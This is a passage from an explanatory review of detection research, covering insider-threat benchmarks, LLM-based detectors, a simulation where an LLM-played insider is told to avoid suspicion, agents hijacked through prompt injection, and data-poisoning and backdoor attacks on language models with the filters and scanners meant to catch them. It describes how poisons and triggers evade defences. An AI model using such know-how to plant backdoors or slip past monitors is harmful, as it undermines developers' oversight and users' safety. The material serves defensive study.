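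The simulated office is also dated. Flynt notes that it has no records from the identity services that now handle many company logins, or the chat threads and work tickets of a modern office. Its text is plainly artificial. *DMFI* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows a session whose web pages contain strings of unrelated words, such as "native 1967 first 1867 brought". The WikiLeaks page that the insider visits contains "spy bait bait distort evade". The paper's language model gives that page an anomaly score of 0.83 and none of the others more than 0.21. A model can do well on such data by recognising words associated with spying, which would be little help in detecting a real thief.

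### Counting days or counting people

Kausar and colleagues show how much a score can depend on whether results are counted by user-day or by person. They ran an isolation forest on 252 employees from release 4.2. For the same alerts, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.042 by user-day and 0.609 by person.

The difference arises because a single alert is enough to count a person as caught. The published rates imply that the forest flagged about 7,700 of the 76,622 user-days, including only about 180 of the 966 malicious ones. About 2.4% of its alerts were therefore correct, compared with 1.3% if it had picked days at random. Yet it flagged 63 of the 70 insiders at least once, along with 74 innocent colleagues. Software that raises this many alerts will eventually flag most insiders, perhaps for a day on which they did nothing wrong.

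The researchers' own detector did better. It caught 57 insiders and wrongly flagged 42 innocent people, for an F1 of 0.675 by person but only 0.088 by user-day. Flagging all 252 employees would have scored 0.43 by person, because insiders make up 28% of this subset, compared with 7% of the full simulated company. If the detector flagged innocent staff at the same rate across the full company, it would flag about 215 of them to catch the same 57 insiders. The CERT data is synthetic, although Kausar and colleagues call it real and treat this as a test outside simulation. Even the full company has a far higher share of malicious insiders than most employers should expect.

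The count by person may be more useful to an analyst deciding which employee to investigate. But the analyst's workload depends on the number of alerts, and an investigation is more likely to succeed if the alert identifies the day something happened.

### Language models as detectors

In 2025 and 2026 researchers tested many detectors built on language models. Some trained a model on labelled logs, and others asked a general-purpose model to classify the logs.

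Kong and colleagues took the first approach. They treated each user's activity over a day as a session, trained one copy of a model on normal sessions and another on malicious ones, and scored each new session by the difference between the two. On release 4.2, the system reached 95% precision and 93% recall, with a false-positive rate of 0.9%, but about one session in five was malicious. If only 2 user-days in 10,000 were malicious, as assumed earlier, only about 2% of alerts would be real at the same recall and false-positive rate. The system also learned from labelled attacks. The people in the test were different from those in training, but the test insiders came from the same small set of scripts, so the result is weak evidence that the system would detect new kinds of attack.

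Their table of competing methods lists 71% precision and 72% recall for the isolation forest on release 4.2, while the results of Kausar and colleagues imply about 2% and 19%. The larger share of malicious sessions explains much of the gap in precision, but the gap in recall must come from other choices, such as which measurements the researchers gave the algorithm.

Alghamdi and colleagues used language models that they had not trained on attacks. One model assigns risk scores to each window of ten consecutive events, and a second classifies the windows as harmless or malicious. All the windows come from the logs of the 99 insiders in release 5.2, mostly from around the time of an attack, and 46% of them are malicious. The best version reached an F1 of 64.1%. Flagging every window would have scored 63.1%, and the detector nearly did that, flagging 94% of malicious windows and about 86% of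 harmless ones. On a second dataset, which simulates a network intrusion, the best F1 was 50.9%, below the 53.5% for flagging everything. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is rich in attacks and describe detection on the second dataset as no better than chance.

One of their comparisons suggests that a personal baseline helps. With one pair of models, showing the detector similar past activity by the same user raised the share of harmless windows it correctly cleared from 13% to 33%. The F1 score fell because recall fell, and the sample contains so many attacks that a detector can get a high F1 score by flagging nearly everything.

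*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) reports a smaller test, in which two models checked 385 individual log messages, four of them showing insider threats. Both models found all four, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 also flagged about 10% of the harmless messages and GPT-4o about 44%. Four threats are too few to measure recall, since a detector that missed 40% of threats would still catch all four 13% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also generated the messages, and each one included a field stating whether the company had approved the application in use. Both models are now old, so their false-positive rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

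In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) staged 75 login scenarios on a test network, 51 of them anomalous. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, missed 12% of the anomalous scenarios. The rules in Wazuh, a widely used security product, missed 69%, and a statistical anomaly detector in another product, OpenSearch, missed 75%. In 20 borderline cases, the language model missed 20% and the other two missed at least 80%. But the language model was given a written description of each scenario and a list of seven cues to consider, while the other products had to work from the logs. In practice, a person or another program would have to write those descriptions first. The test also had only 24 harmless scenarios, too few to measure false alarms at the low rates that matter in practice.

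The table puts the results into the same terms. Some of the rates follow from counts and scores in the papers.

| Study | Unit counted | Malicious share | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kausar and colleagues, own detector | User-day | 1.3% | 20% | 4% |
| Kausar and colleagues, own detector | Person | 28% | 81% | 23% |
| Kong and colleagues | Daily session | About 20% | 93% | 0.9% |
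| Alghamdi and colleagues, best version | Ten-event window | 46% | 94% | 86% |
| Gelman and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Log message | 1% | 100% | 10% |
| Henshaw and Karmakar, Llama 3.1 8B | Login scenario | 68% | 88% | 8% |

A detector may score well without having learned to recognise malicious behaviour. Angdembay trained a language model on the logs of innocent employees in release 4.2 and measured how well its scores ranked malicious days above harmless ones. The usual measure is the chance that a random malicious day outscores a random harmless day, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. In this dataset 99.5% of such pairs compare two different people, so the measure is a poor test of whether the model can tell a person's malicious days from their harmless ones. When Angdembay compared each insider's malicious days only with the same person's harmless days, the result was 0.68.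 It rose to 0.85 when the score counted only what the person did and ignored how well the model predicted fields such as their job and simulated personality, which shows that part of the original score had depended on who the employee was.

Angdembay also tested a common way of explaining alerts, which is to find the features inside the model that are most active on malicious days and present them as the reason for the score. Removing five such features worsened the model's predictions, but no more on malicious days than on ordinary ones. An analyst who treated those features as evidence of wrongdoing would have been misled.

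### Harder data and real logins

In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a harder simulation called ChimeraLog. Language-model agents play the staff of a technology company, a finance firm and a medical institution, each with 20 people. They hold meetings, write emails and edit files for a simulated month, while some carry out attacks of 15 types. Existing detectors that averaged an F1 of 0.99 on CERT averaged 0.83 on ChimeraLog. Their scores fell considerably further when the test data differed from the training data.

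That drop is good evidence that scores on CERT overstate what detectors can do, but weaker evidence about how they would perform in a real company. About a fifth of ChimeraLog's 25 billion log entries come from attacks, so the data is still far easier than real logs in one important respect. Human judges found it about as realistic as a dataset of real student behaviour in a security contest, but data can look realistic without containing the mix of odd, harmless events found in a working office.

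Kausar and colleagues found a similar problem when they moved a detector to a new workplace. They trained a classifier for suspicious email on messages from Enron, the failed energy company whose staff emails became public, and applied it to 2,000 invented emails from an organisation that runs facilities. At its original threshold, the classifier flagged nothing. With an adjusted threshold, it caught 95% of the suspicious messages but flagged 94% of all messages. Further training on the new kind of email fixed this, with an F1 of 0.97, but software had produced those emails from templates, which makes them easier to learn.

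When an attacker uses a stolen account, the log names the victim, a difficulty that the CERT data barely tests. Flynt's simulated company includes a scam in which an attacker telephones an employee and then logs in to that employee's account. Software that examines each person separately detects only a successful login by the right user. It has to connect the login with the phone call to spot the attack. Among the ten language models Flynt tested, the better ones recognised the attack and cleared the account's owner, while the weaker ones recognised it but blamed the owner.

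Flynt's benchmark has only three insiders and appears to score detection per person. Eight of the ten models tied at the triage stage with an F1 of 0.80, the score for flagging two of the three insiders and nobody else. Models with equally accurate final verdicts differed by up to a hundredfold in the number of false alarms they raised at triage. A buyer who compared only verdict accuracy would miss this difference, which matters most to an analyst's daily work.

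Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) has published 58 days of anonymised records from its own network. They include about a billion login events, of which 749 are from break-ins by a red team. A detector that flagged one harmless login in 10,000 would raise about 1,800 false alarms a day on this data, and at most 0.7% of its alerts would be real. The background activity is real and more varied than in a simulation, but the attacks are staged and come from only four computers. A detector could therefore score well by flagging logins from those machines. It is also uncertain whether all the other logins were harmless.

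### An insider played by a language model

None of these datasets contains an insider who tries to adapt to the people watching. *HBEE* (Ferrel, 2026) simulated one in May 2026. Ferrel preregistered the experiment, fixing the predictions and analysis in writing before running it, which is standard in medical trials but rare in security research.

The simulated company has 100 employees, all played by the same language model, who post in five chat channels and can name a colleague they suspect. In four of the five sets of runs, one employee is an insider told to smuggle out data. Half of these insiders are also told to be cautious and avoid standing out. Employees can see whom their colleagues suspect in only some of the runs. Ferrel completed 95 valid runs out of 100.

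Ferrel predicted that colleagues would suspect the insider more than a random innocent employee, but the opposite happened. At the sixtieth of 100 time steps, no colleagues suspected the median insider, while two suspected the median innocent employee.

The paper attributes this to the insider's discretion, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of discretion. It pools insiders who were told to be discreet with insiders who were not, and it takes the innocent employees from separate runs that had no insider. Ferrel rated samples of messages from the insiders told to be discreet and found them convincingly discreet in only 17 of 40 runs, partly because a scripted crisis forced everyone to write in a fixed format. The paper also argues that detectors which pool colleagues' suspicions backfire against a discreet insider, but the suspicion counts cannot show whether this is true because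 they come only from runs in which employees judged alone.

A second measure ranked all 100 employees by a simulated UEBA score. When employees judged alone, insiders without instructions to be discreet had a median rank of 51, which is what chance would produce, so the instructions had little room to make insiders harder to detect. Across all usable runs, the instructions moved the average rank by about one place when employees judged alone and by about five when they shared suspicions. Ferrel had decided in advance that a shift of up to five places would count as no effect. But the 95% confidence intervals extend to about 16 places in one direction and between 6 and 10 in the other, so the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable shift.

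The simulated UEBA score also had little data, because the employees produced messages, statements of what they were working on and reports of stress, but no file reads or logins. Evading this score is therefore no evidence that an insider could evade software that monitors files.

Ferrel's simulation failed the study's own realism check, which used the Gini coefficient, a measure that is 0 if everyone communicates equally and approaches 1 if a few people account for nearly all communication. The simulation scored 0.21 and the Enron email network 0.73, while the preregistered limit for the difference was 0.10. One figure is based on pairs of people and the other on individuals, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. In a real office, most people rarely see most of their colleagues' messages, so suspicion would spread differently. Ferrel therefore limits the claims to the simulated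 setting. A planned repeat with a different language model had not taken place when the paper appeared.

### Why software agents are harder to baseline than people

It is easier to define normal behaviour for a simple script than for any employee, because the script runs the same job at the same hour. A backup program that emails a payroll file stands out at once. But agents built on language models choose their own steps, which undermines most parts of the method.

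Suppose an agent reads 10 files on nine days out of ten, and 5,000 on the tenth because somebody asks it to reorganise an archive. Its average is 509 files a day, with a standard deviation of about 1,500. If a thief then uses the agent to copy 3,000 files in a day, the z-score is only 1.7, compared with 4.5 for the accountant reading an extra 45. Separate baselines for each kind of task would help, but the software would need a way to identify which task the agent was doing.

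Time and place are also less informative for agents. People sleep, and they usually work from a few places on one or two devices, so a login at 3 a.m. from another country is a useful signal. An agent may work at any hour from a data centre, and if an attacker hijacks it through prompt injection, it keeps using the same machine and credentials. Henshaw and Karmakar list highly consistent interactions among the possible signs of an automated attack, but such consistency may be normal for an agent.

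Many agents do not exist long enough for the software to learn a baseline. Gartner's analysts told buyers to allow at least 30 days for this, but a company may start an agent for a single task and delete it within the hour. A longer-lived agent can change overnight when its developer replaces the underlying model or edits its instructions. Under the NSA's rule of thumb, such an abrupt change looks more like an attack than drift.

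It is also often unclear who or what is using an account. Several agents may share one service account, or an agent may work under the login of the employee who started it. In the second case, the agent's activity becomes part of the employee's baseline, and 85 file reads in a day may no longer look unusual for that account. If something goes wrong, the account holder's name appears in the log, as it did in Flynt's telephone scam, and investigators have to find out whether the person, the agent or an intruder was responsible.

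Peer groups sometimes work better for agents than for people. A thousand copies of one agent doing the same job should behave alike, so a single hijacked copy may be easier to spot than a dishonest accountant. But if all the copies read the same poisoned document, the whole group changes together and none stands out.

These experiments offer little direct evidence of how well a detector would cope with agents doing the work that companies give to agents, because the language-model agents in ChimeraLog and HBEE play people with office jobs. Instead of using a baseline for each account, a detector could compare every action an agent takes with its assigned task. An agent asked to summarise a sales report, for example, has no reason to open payroll files. This comparison needs a reliable record of who assigned which task to which agent, and a way to judge whether an action fits the task. The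 judge will often be another language model, which an attacker can also try to mislead.

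## Experiments on finding poisoned training data

Monitoring accounts does not help if the data was already bad when it arrived, like the page with false advice about insulin. A company can instead inspect the data or the model trained on it. These methods are easier to test than software that watches staff, because researchers can poison a public dataset, count how many of the poisoned examples a detector finds, and retrain the model to see whether the attack still works.

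### Removing outliers

The simplest detectors treat each training example as a list of numbers, such as the word counts of an email, and discard examples that lie far from the rest. Poisoned examples that closely resemble ordinary data should not change the model much, so harmful ones should look unusual.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five versions of this idea in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), using classifiers that sort items into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. The first version discards examples that lie far from the average of their class. The second does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class averages. The third trains a model on all the data and discards the examples that the model fits worst. The fourth works like the PCA detector on the Abilene network and discards examples that the main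 patterns in the data explain poorly. The fifth discards examples whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away.

These filters stopped all the existing attacks that the researchers tried, but the researchers then designed new ones to get past them. Adding poisons equal to 3% of the clean data raised a spam filter's error rate on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The nearest-neighbour filter failed because the poisons were close together, so each had near neighbours. Ozbek and colleagues later found the same weakness in detectors for the water plant. Filters based on class averages were harder to fool by clustering, so the researchers searched for the most damaging points that still fell within those filters' limits.

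This attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which is more than most real attackers would know, and the experiment used simple linear classifiers. But it showed that harmful data doesn't have to look odd.

### Looking at what the model has learned

Poisoned examples can be hard to spot in raw data even when the attacker has not optimised them. If an attacker changes one pixel in a photograph of a plane and labels it "bird", the picture still looks like an ordinary plane. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argued that a network trained on such pictures will amplify the difference between them and ordinary pictures, because the changed pixel strongly predicts the label "bird".

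Their method first trains a network on the suspect data. For every image with a given label, it takes the representation, a list of numbers that one of the network's later layers computes from the image. It subtracts the average representation for that label, which centres the data, and then finds the direction in which the centred representations vary most, known as the top singular vector. The outlier score of an image *x* is

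score = ((R(x) − average R) · v)²

where *R(x)* is its representation and *v* is the top singular vector. The method removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs in each of ten classes. With only 250 poisoned images in the training data, the network misclassified about 90% of test images that carried the trigger. Removing the high-scoring images often eliminated every poison, and the retrained network then did almost as well on test images with the trigger as a network trained without poisons. The poisons did not stand out when the researchers applied the same calculation to the raw pixels.

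The method does need an upper limit on the number of poisons, and it removes 1.5 times that many images from every class because the defender does not know which class the attacker chose. With a limit of 250, it would discard 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. It also works best when poisons are common. Tran and colleagues proved that it can separate the two groups if the distance between their averages is at least

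σ × √(6/ε)

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ is a limit on how widely each group spreads in any direction. For a share of 5% this is about 11σ, and for 0.1% it is about 77σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work at smaller distances, but the proof offers little reassurance about rare poisons.

Activation clustering takes the final-layer activations for each class, splits them into two clusters and flags the smaller one. This works if the clearest division within the class is between clean and poisoned images. In a class of bird images, for example, if the clearest division is between seabirds and songbirds, the method may discard the seabirds.

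Influence methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. Each example changes the model's parameters during training, and the estimate measures how far that change moves the model towards the output. Poisoned examples should rank near the top when the output is one the attacker wanted. The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Data Poisoning Detection* warns that the analysis can take hours or days for a dataset with millions of examples. It also needs an output to investigate, and Tran and colleagues point out that a backdoored model makes no unusual errors on ordinary test data. Influence methods are therefore better suited to tracing the cause of a failure than to finding a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

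Attackers soon found ways around the methods that rely on representations. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, including 100 poisons with plausible labels and no visible trigger. The method flagged 135 images, and for most pairs of classes none of them was a poison. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 17 poisons, so the poisons must have looked more typical than the clean images. In 2023 Qi and co-authors tested the assumption that poisoned and clean examples separate in a trained model, and showed that an adaptive attacker can make their representations similar while the backdoor keeps working.

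### Two filters from 2026

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to find properties of poisoned data that an attacker cannot remove without weakening the attack. A small number of poisoned examples can change a model only if they all push it the same way, so the researchers expected them to leave repeated patterns across the dataset.

TraceGuard filters image-caption pairs. It uses existing public models to find the nearest neighbours of each image and caption, and checks whether similar images have similar captions. It also looks for short phrases that recur across the dataset, and for phrases that make a caption match its image's neighbours less well. From these checks it calculates six measurements for each pair, combines them into five rankings, and flags pairs that come near the top of several. The number it removes depends on how sharply the flagged group differs from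 the rest, so the defender does not have to guess how many pairs are poisoned.

Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of poisons and 5.4% of clean pairs. The next-best filter by recall found 46.9% of poisons and removed 23% of clean pairs. After retraining on the filtered data, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 set-ups, though in one of those it had hardly ever worked before filtering. High recall did not always stop an attack: TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisons in one case, but the attack's success rate was 93% before filtering and 94% afterwards. In a separate test of the same attack, removing every poison cut the success rate to under 2%.

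Li and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers who knew exactly how TraceGuard works. For one attack, altering both images and wording reduced TraceGuard's recall to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate with no defence in place from 87% to 8%. This supports the idea that some traces are hard to hide without weakening the attack. A second attack was more worrying because varying the wording cut recall to 13% and raised the success rate after filtering from under 2% to 16%.

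TraceGuard also removed between 5% and 10% of the data in datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of a clean dataset drawn from several sources, so a large number of removals is not evidence of an attack. When the researchers varied the amount of poison in one attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates they tested below 5%.

The method of Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, is for a defender who has already confirmed a few poisons. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the defender has 22 verified images, made up of two clean ones from each class and two poisons. A network trained on a different collection of photographs converts every image into a list of numbers, and the software compares each unverified image with the 22:

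poison score = Σ wⱼgⱼ ÷ Σ wⱼ

Here *gⱼ* is 1 if verified image *j* is a poison and 0 if it is clean, and the weight *wⱼ* grows exponentially with the similarity between the two images. The software removes any image with a score of at least 0.5.

The first experiments used three attacks that aim to make a model misclassify one chosen photograph. In every setting, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisons hidden among 50,000 images, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean, but they made up only about 0.6% to 1% of all the clean images. Against one of these attacks, a competing method also reduced success to 5%, but it discarded about 20,000 images.

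Han and colleagues then compared SAGE with older methods on four backdoor attacks that poison 1% of the training data without changing any labels. The figures are each attack's success rate after the defence. SPECTRE is a refinement of spectral signatures.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
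| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

Activation clustering worked very well against Narcissus but was useless against the other three attacks, so testing it only on Narcissus would have badly misled a defender. Another method, FLARE, held the success rate of all four attacks to about 10% or less, but it reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary images from about 95% to around 50%, which would make most models unusable.

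SAGE's main weakness is that somebody has to find the first poisons. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons that alter an image slightly and leave its label unchanged. SAGE also needs the confirmed poisons to resemble the rest. An attacker could make the poisons less alike, though this would probably make them less effective. Han and colleagues did not test this or any other adaptive attack. SAGE therefore looks more useful for cleaning up after a known attack than for discovering one.

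### Attacks designed to be inconspicuous

An attacker may not need to know which defence the victim uses. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict a number, such as when an aircraft engine will need maintenance. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and chooses poisoned data by weighing the damage it does against the risk of detection. These attacks got past the leading defences, some of which made the model less accurate than no defence at all.

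One likely reason is that most of these defences need to know what share of the data is poisoned. They discard good data if the guess is too high and keep poisoned points if it is too low. The researchers' alternative, BayesClean, judges each point against the model's uncertainty about its prediction and does not need to know the share. It did better than earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and used many poisoned points.

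Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attacked world models, which predict the results of a robot's actions so that it can plan ahead. Developers often update such a model with records from robots in use. The simulated attacker altered the recorded outcomes of a small fraction of actions, keeping each change close to the size of the model's ordinary prediction errors. Planning with the poisoned models was much worse on a range of simulated control tasks. The attack evaded a filter for large prediction errors, a statistical test for accumulating drift, and a training method that keeps only the best-fitting data.

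Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had adapted these three defences to the attack, so a defender who expected it might do better. The attacker in their main experiments also knows the victim's model and its starting parameters. The regression result is more discouraging for defenders, because attackers who knew which defence they faced could presumably do at least as much damage.

### Some targets are hard to poison

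Published attacks may look stronger than they are, because researchers usually report an average over randomly chosen targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one of the three attacks used to test SAGE on 100 photographs of planes. They poisoned 1% of the training data to try to make a model mistake each plane for each of the nine other classes in CIFAR-10, and repeated each of the 900 combinations eight times.

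The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the combinations succeeded every time and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. The researchers could partly predict the difficulty by repeatedly training clean models and recording how consistently they classified each photograph. The attack succeeded about 94% of the time for photographs that the models often got wrong, but the rate fell to 47% for some target classes when the models almost always got the photographs right.

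The difficulty of poisoning a target matters most to an attacker who has a particular one in mind. Someone who needs a car to misread one particular stop sign may find that sign hard to poison, while someone who only wants to embarrass a company can choose an easy target. Defenders can use the same measure of difficulty to decide which cases to protect first. Xu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the training data and the model's design, and they note that such attacks do much worse without that knowledge. They did not study backdoors, whose difficulty depends more on the trigger than on the target.

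Some other attacks also need a lot of poisoned data. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, tried to plant a backdoor in software that finds military vehicles in photographs, using a printed patch as the trigger. They succeeded only after poisoning a substantial portion of the data, and questioned whether the attack was practical. Their detector learns to compress and rebuild ordinary images, and flags those that contain a region it rebuilds badly. This method suits conspicuous patches but would probably do little against the subtle changes that SAGE looks for.

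### 250 documents

In several of these experiments, the attacker controls at least 1% of the data. In a dataset of a billion web documents, that would mean planting 10 million. If attackers always needed a fixed share of the data, large language models would be fairly safe because their training datasets are so big.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on an amount of text proportional to their size, and the rest on half or twice that amount. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned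 documents to the training data, each containing ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish.

Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not noticeably weaken the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in smaller experiments, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

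The experiment does not show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial assistant. The leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and companies train them further to be helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive that safety training, though they found that more training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and an ordinary quality filter would probably catch many of the documents that teach it. A backdoor that made an assistant give subtly false medical advice might need more documents, but those documents would be harder to spot.

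Suppose, though, that 250 such documents are hidden among a billion, and that a company's filter has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, well below the rates of TraceGuard and SAGE. The filter will flag about a million clean documents. Even if it also finds all 250 poisoned ones, only about one in 4,000 flagged documents will be poisoned, and no team could read them all.

A company can discard the million documents unread, losing only 0.1% of its data. This makes low precision much less of a problem than it is for security analysts, who have to investigate their alerts. But the discarded documents are likely to include a disproportionate amount of unusual writing, such as text in rare dialects or on obscure subjects.

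Recall then matters more than precision. If a filter catches a share *r* of poisons and the attacker needs *N* to survive, the attacker has to plant

N ÷ (1 − r)

documents. For 250 survivors, this means 2,500 documents at 90% recall and 25,000 at 99%. So even an imperfect filter can make an attack considerably more expensive. But the formula treats recall as fixed, and poisons from one attacker tend to have a lot in common. A filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none, and an attacker who can obtain a copy of the filter can keep rewriting until the documents pass.

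### Data with nothing to find

Most filters look for suspicious content. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that data can change a model's behaviour even when its content appears unrelated to that behaviour.

Researchers instructed a language model to favour owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers repeated the experiment with a model they had trained to behave badly, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Models trained on the remaining numbers sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

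The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different parameters. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If two models begin with the same parameters and one changes slightly, a small step of training the other on the first one's outputs will move it in a similar direction, whatever those outputs are about. The numbers contain information that affects this family of models but means nothing to a reader. The researchers also asked language models to look for the hidden trait, but they could not reliably find it.

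This makes the effect less useful to attackers, who would need to supply data generated by a model related to the victim's. That is plausible, because many developers start from the same few public models and train them on text generated by other models. The researchers did not use the effect to plant a backdoor with a trigger, so the work so far shows what filters can miss but does not test an attack. Inspecting the content more carefully would not solve the problem, since a person who checked every number would find nothing wrong.

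### Scanning the finished model

A company that downloads a model may have only the model to examine, not its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that the researchers built at Microsoft for this purpose. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. The researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned training examples more readily than clean ones.

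The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It repeats this with 510 different text-generation settings and looks for strings that recur in the outputs. It then places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and measures three things. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its usual answer, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

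A search for a backdoor does not have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, one token of a five-token trigger did so about half the time. *TokenScanner* (2026) found that fragments of a trigger, and words close to it, usually worked in add-ons for image generators too.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produces one fixed phrase, and it detected 36. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are good results for a method that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would produce no false alarms about once in 18 tries. That rate would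 be tolerable for a company checking three models but not for a website hosting hundreds of thousands.

The scanner's last step also depends on what the backdoor does. For fixed phrases, it checks whether the answers to different questions become alike, and for code it counts security flaws. A backdoor that subtly changed medical advice would need a different test. Microsoft said when it announced the scanner that the tool works best on fixed responses, requires access to the model's files and should be one of several layers of defence.

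*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) casts doubt on the scanner's starting point. It examined a model whose trigger is a topic and tone, an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter, rather than a fixed string. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. The test used a single setting and short outputs and did not run the full scanner, which might have done better. But a search for recurring strings is unlikely to find a trigger without fixed wording. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers based on meaning when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

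Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, but they suggest that such an attacker could train the model further so that only the exact trigger works. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a related technique, in which a backdoor needs one phrase in the developer's instructions and another in the user's message, and extra training ensures that neither works alone. The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues also rule out a scanner that finds every backdoor, if their cryptographic assumptions hold.

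### Controlling where data comes from

A company can control which sources it accepts and keep a record, called provenance, of where every document came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since. These measures are an alternative to judging whether a document looks poisoned.

Signed snapshots would stop an attacker from poisoning training data by buying a lapsed domain. The publisher of a list of web addresses stores a hash of each page when compiling the list, and signs the hashes so that nobody can replace them unnoticed. If a page's text later changes, a developer who downloads it will find that the hash no longer matches and reject the page. This check also throws away many good pages, because honest owners update theirs too.

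For sites that anyone can edit, a developer could use only edits that have survived for a few weeks, which gives volunteers time to undo malicious ones. This could prevent a lot of poisoning. The 6.5% of Wikipedia that an attacker could potentially alter would make up about 0.27% of one common training dataset, according to Souly and colleagues. That is well over 1,000 times the share that was enough to plant a backdoor in their largest models.

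If 250 documents are enough to poison a model, the limit on each source also has to be a fixed number of documents rather than a percentage. Kloft and Laskov showed that an attacker with a small share of the data cannot move a simple detector very far, but a limit of 1% per source would still allow 10 million documents in a billion. If a developer accepted at most ten documents from each little-known website, the attacker would need at least 25 websites. An attacker could afford that many lapsed domains, but 25 sites that recently changed owners and share an unusual phrase are easier to notice than one. Large sites would need a limit per contributor instead, because a limit per site would exclude most of Wikipedia.

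Once a detector flags a document and an analyst confirms that it is poisoned, provenance records show what else came from the same source. Those documents can supply the verified examples that SAGE needs. Provenance may also be the only practical defence against subliminal learning, since a record of which model generated a dataset reveals a risk that inspecting its numbers does not.

Source controls do not show that a document is true, and an attacker who steals a trusted supplier's account inherits its good record. The evidence for them is also weaker, because these experiments measured how many poisons TraceGuard and SAGE find but not how much poison source controls would keep out. The case for source controls therefore rests mainly on reasoning about known attacks. However, an attacker cannot get past them just by rewording a document, as they might with a filter that reads content.

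## Experiments on spotting manipulated inputs

Clean training data does not protect a model from manipulated inputs it receives later, such as an altered photograph, a jailbreak or a web page with hidden commands.

### How a detector judges an input

Some detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe one that works on a photograph's representation in a late layer of the network. The detector compares this with the representations of training photographs that carry the label the network has just chosen:

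score(x) = average over s of exp(−d(x, s)² ÷ σ²)

Here *d(x, s)* is the distance between the new photograph and training photograph *s*, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. If the network classifies a doctored stop sign as a speed limit sign, the image should lie far from real speed limit signs and get a low score.

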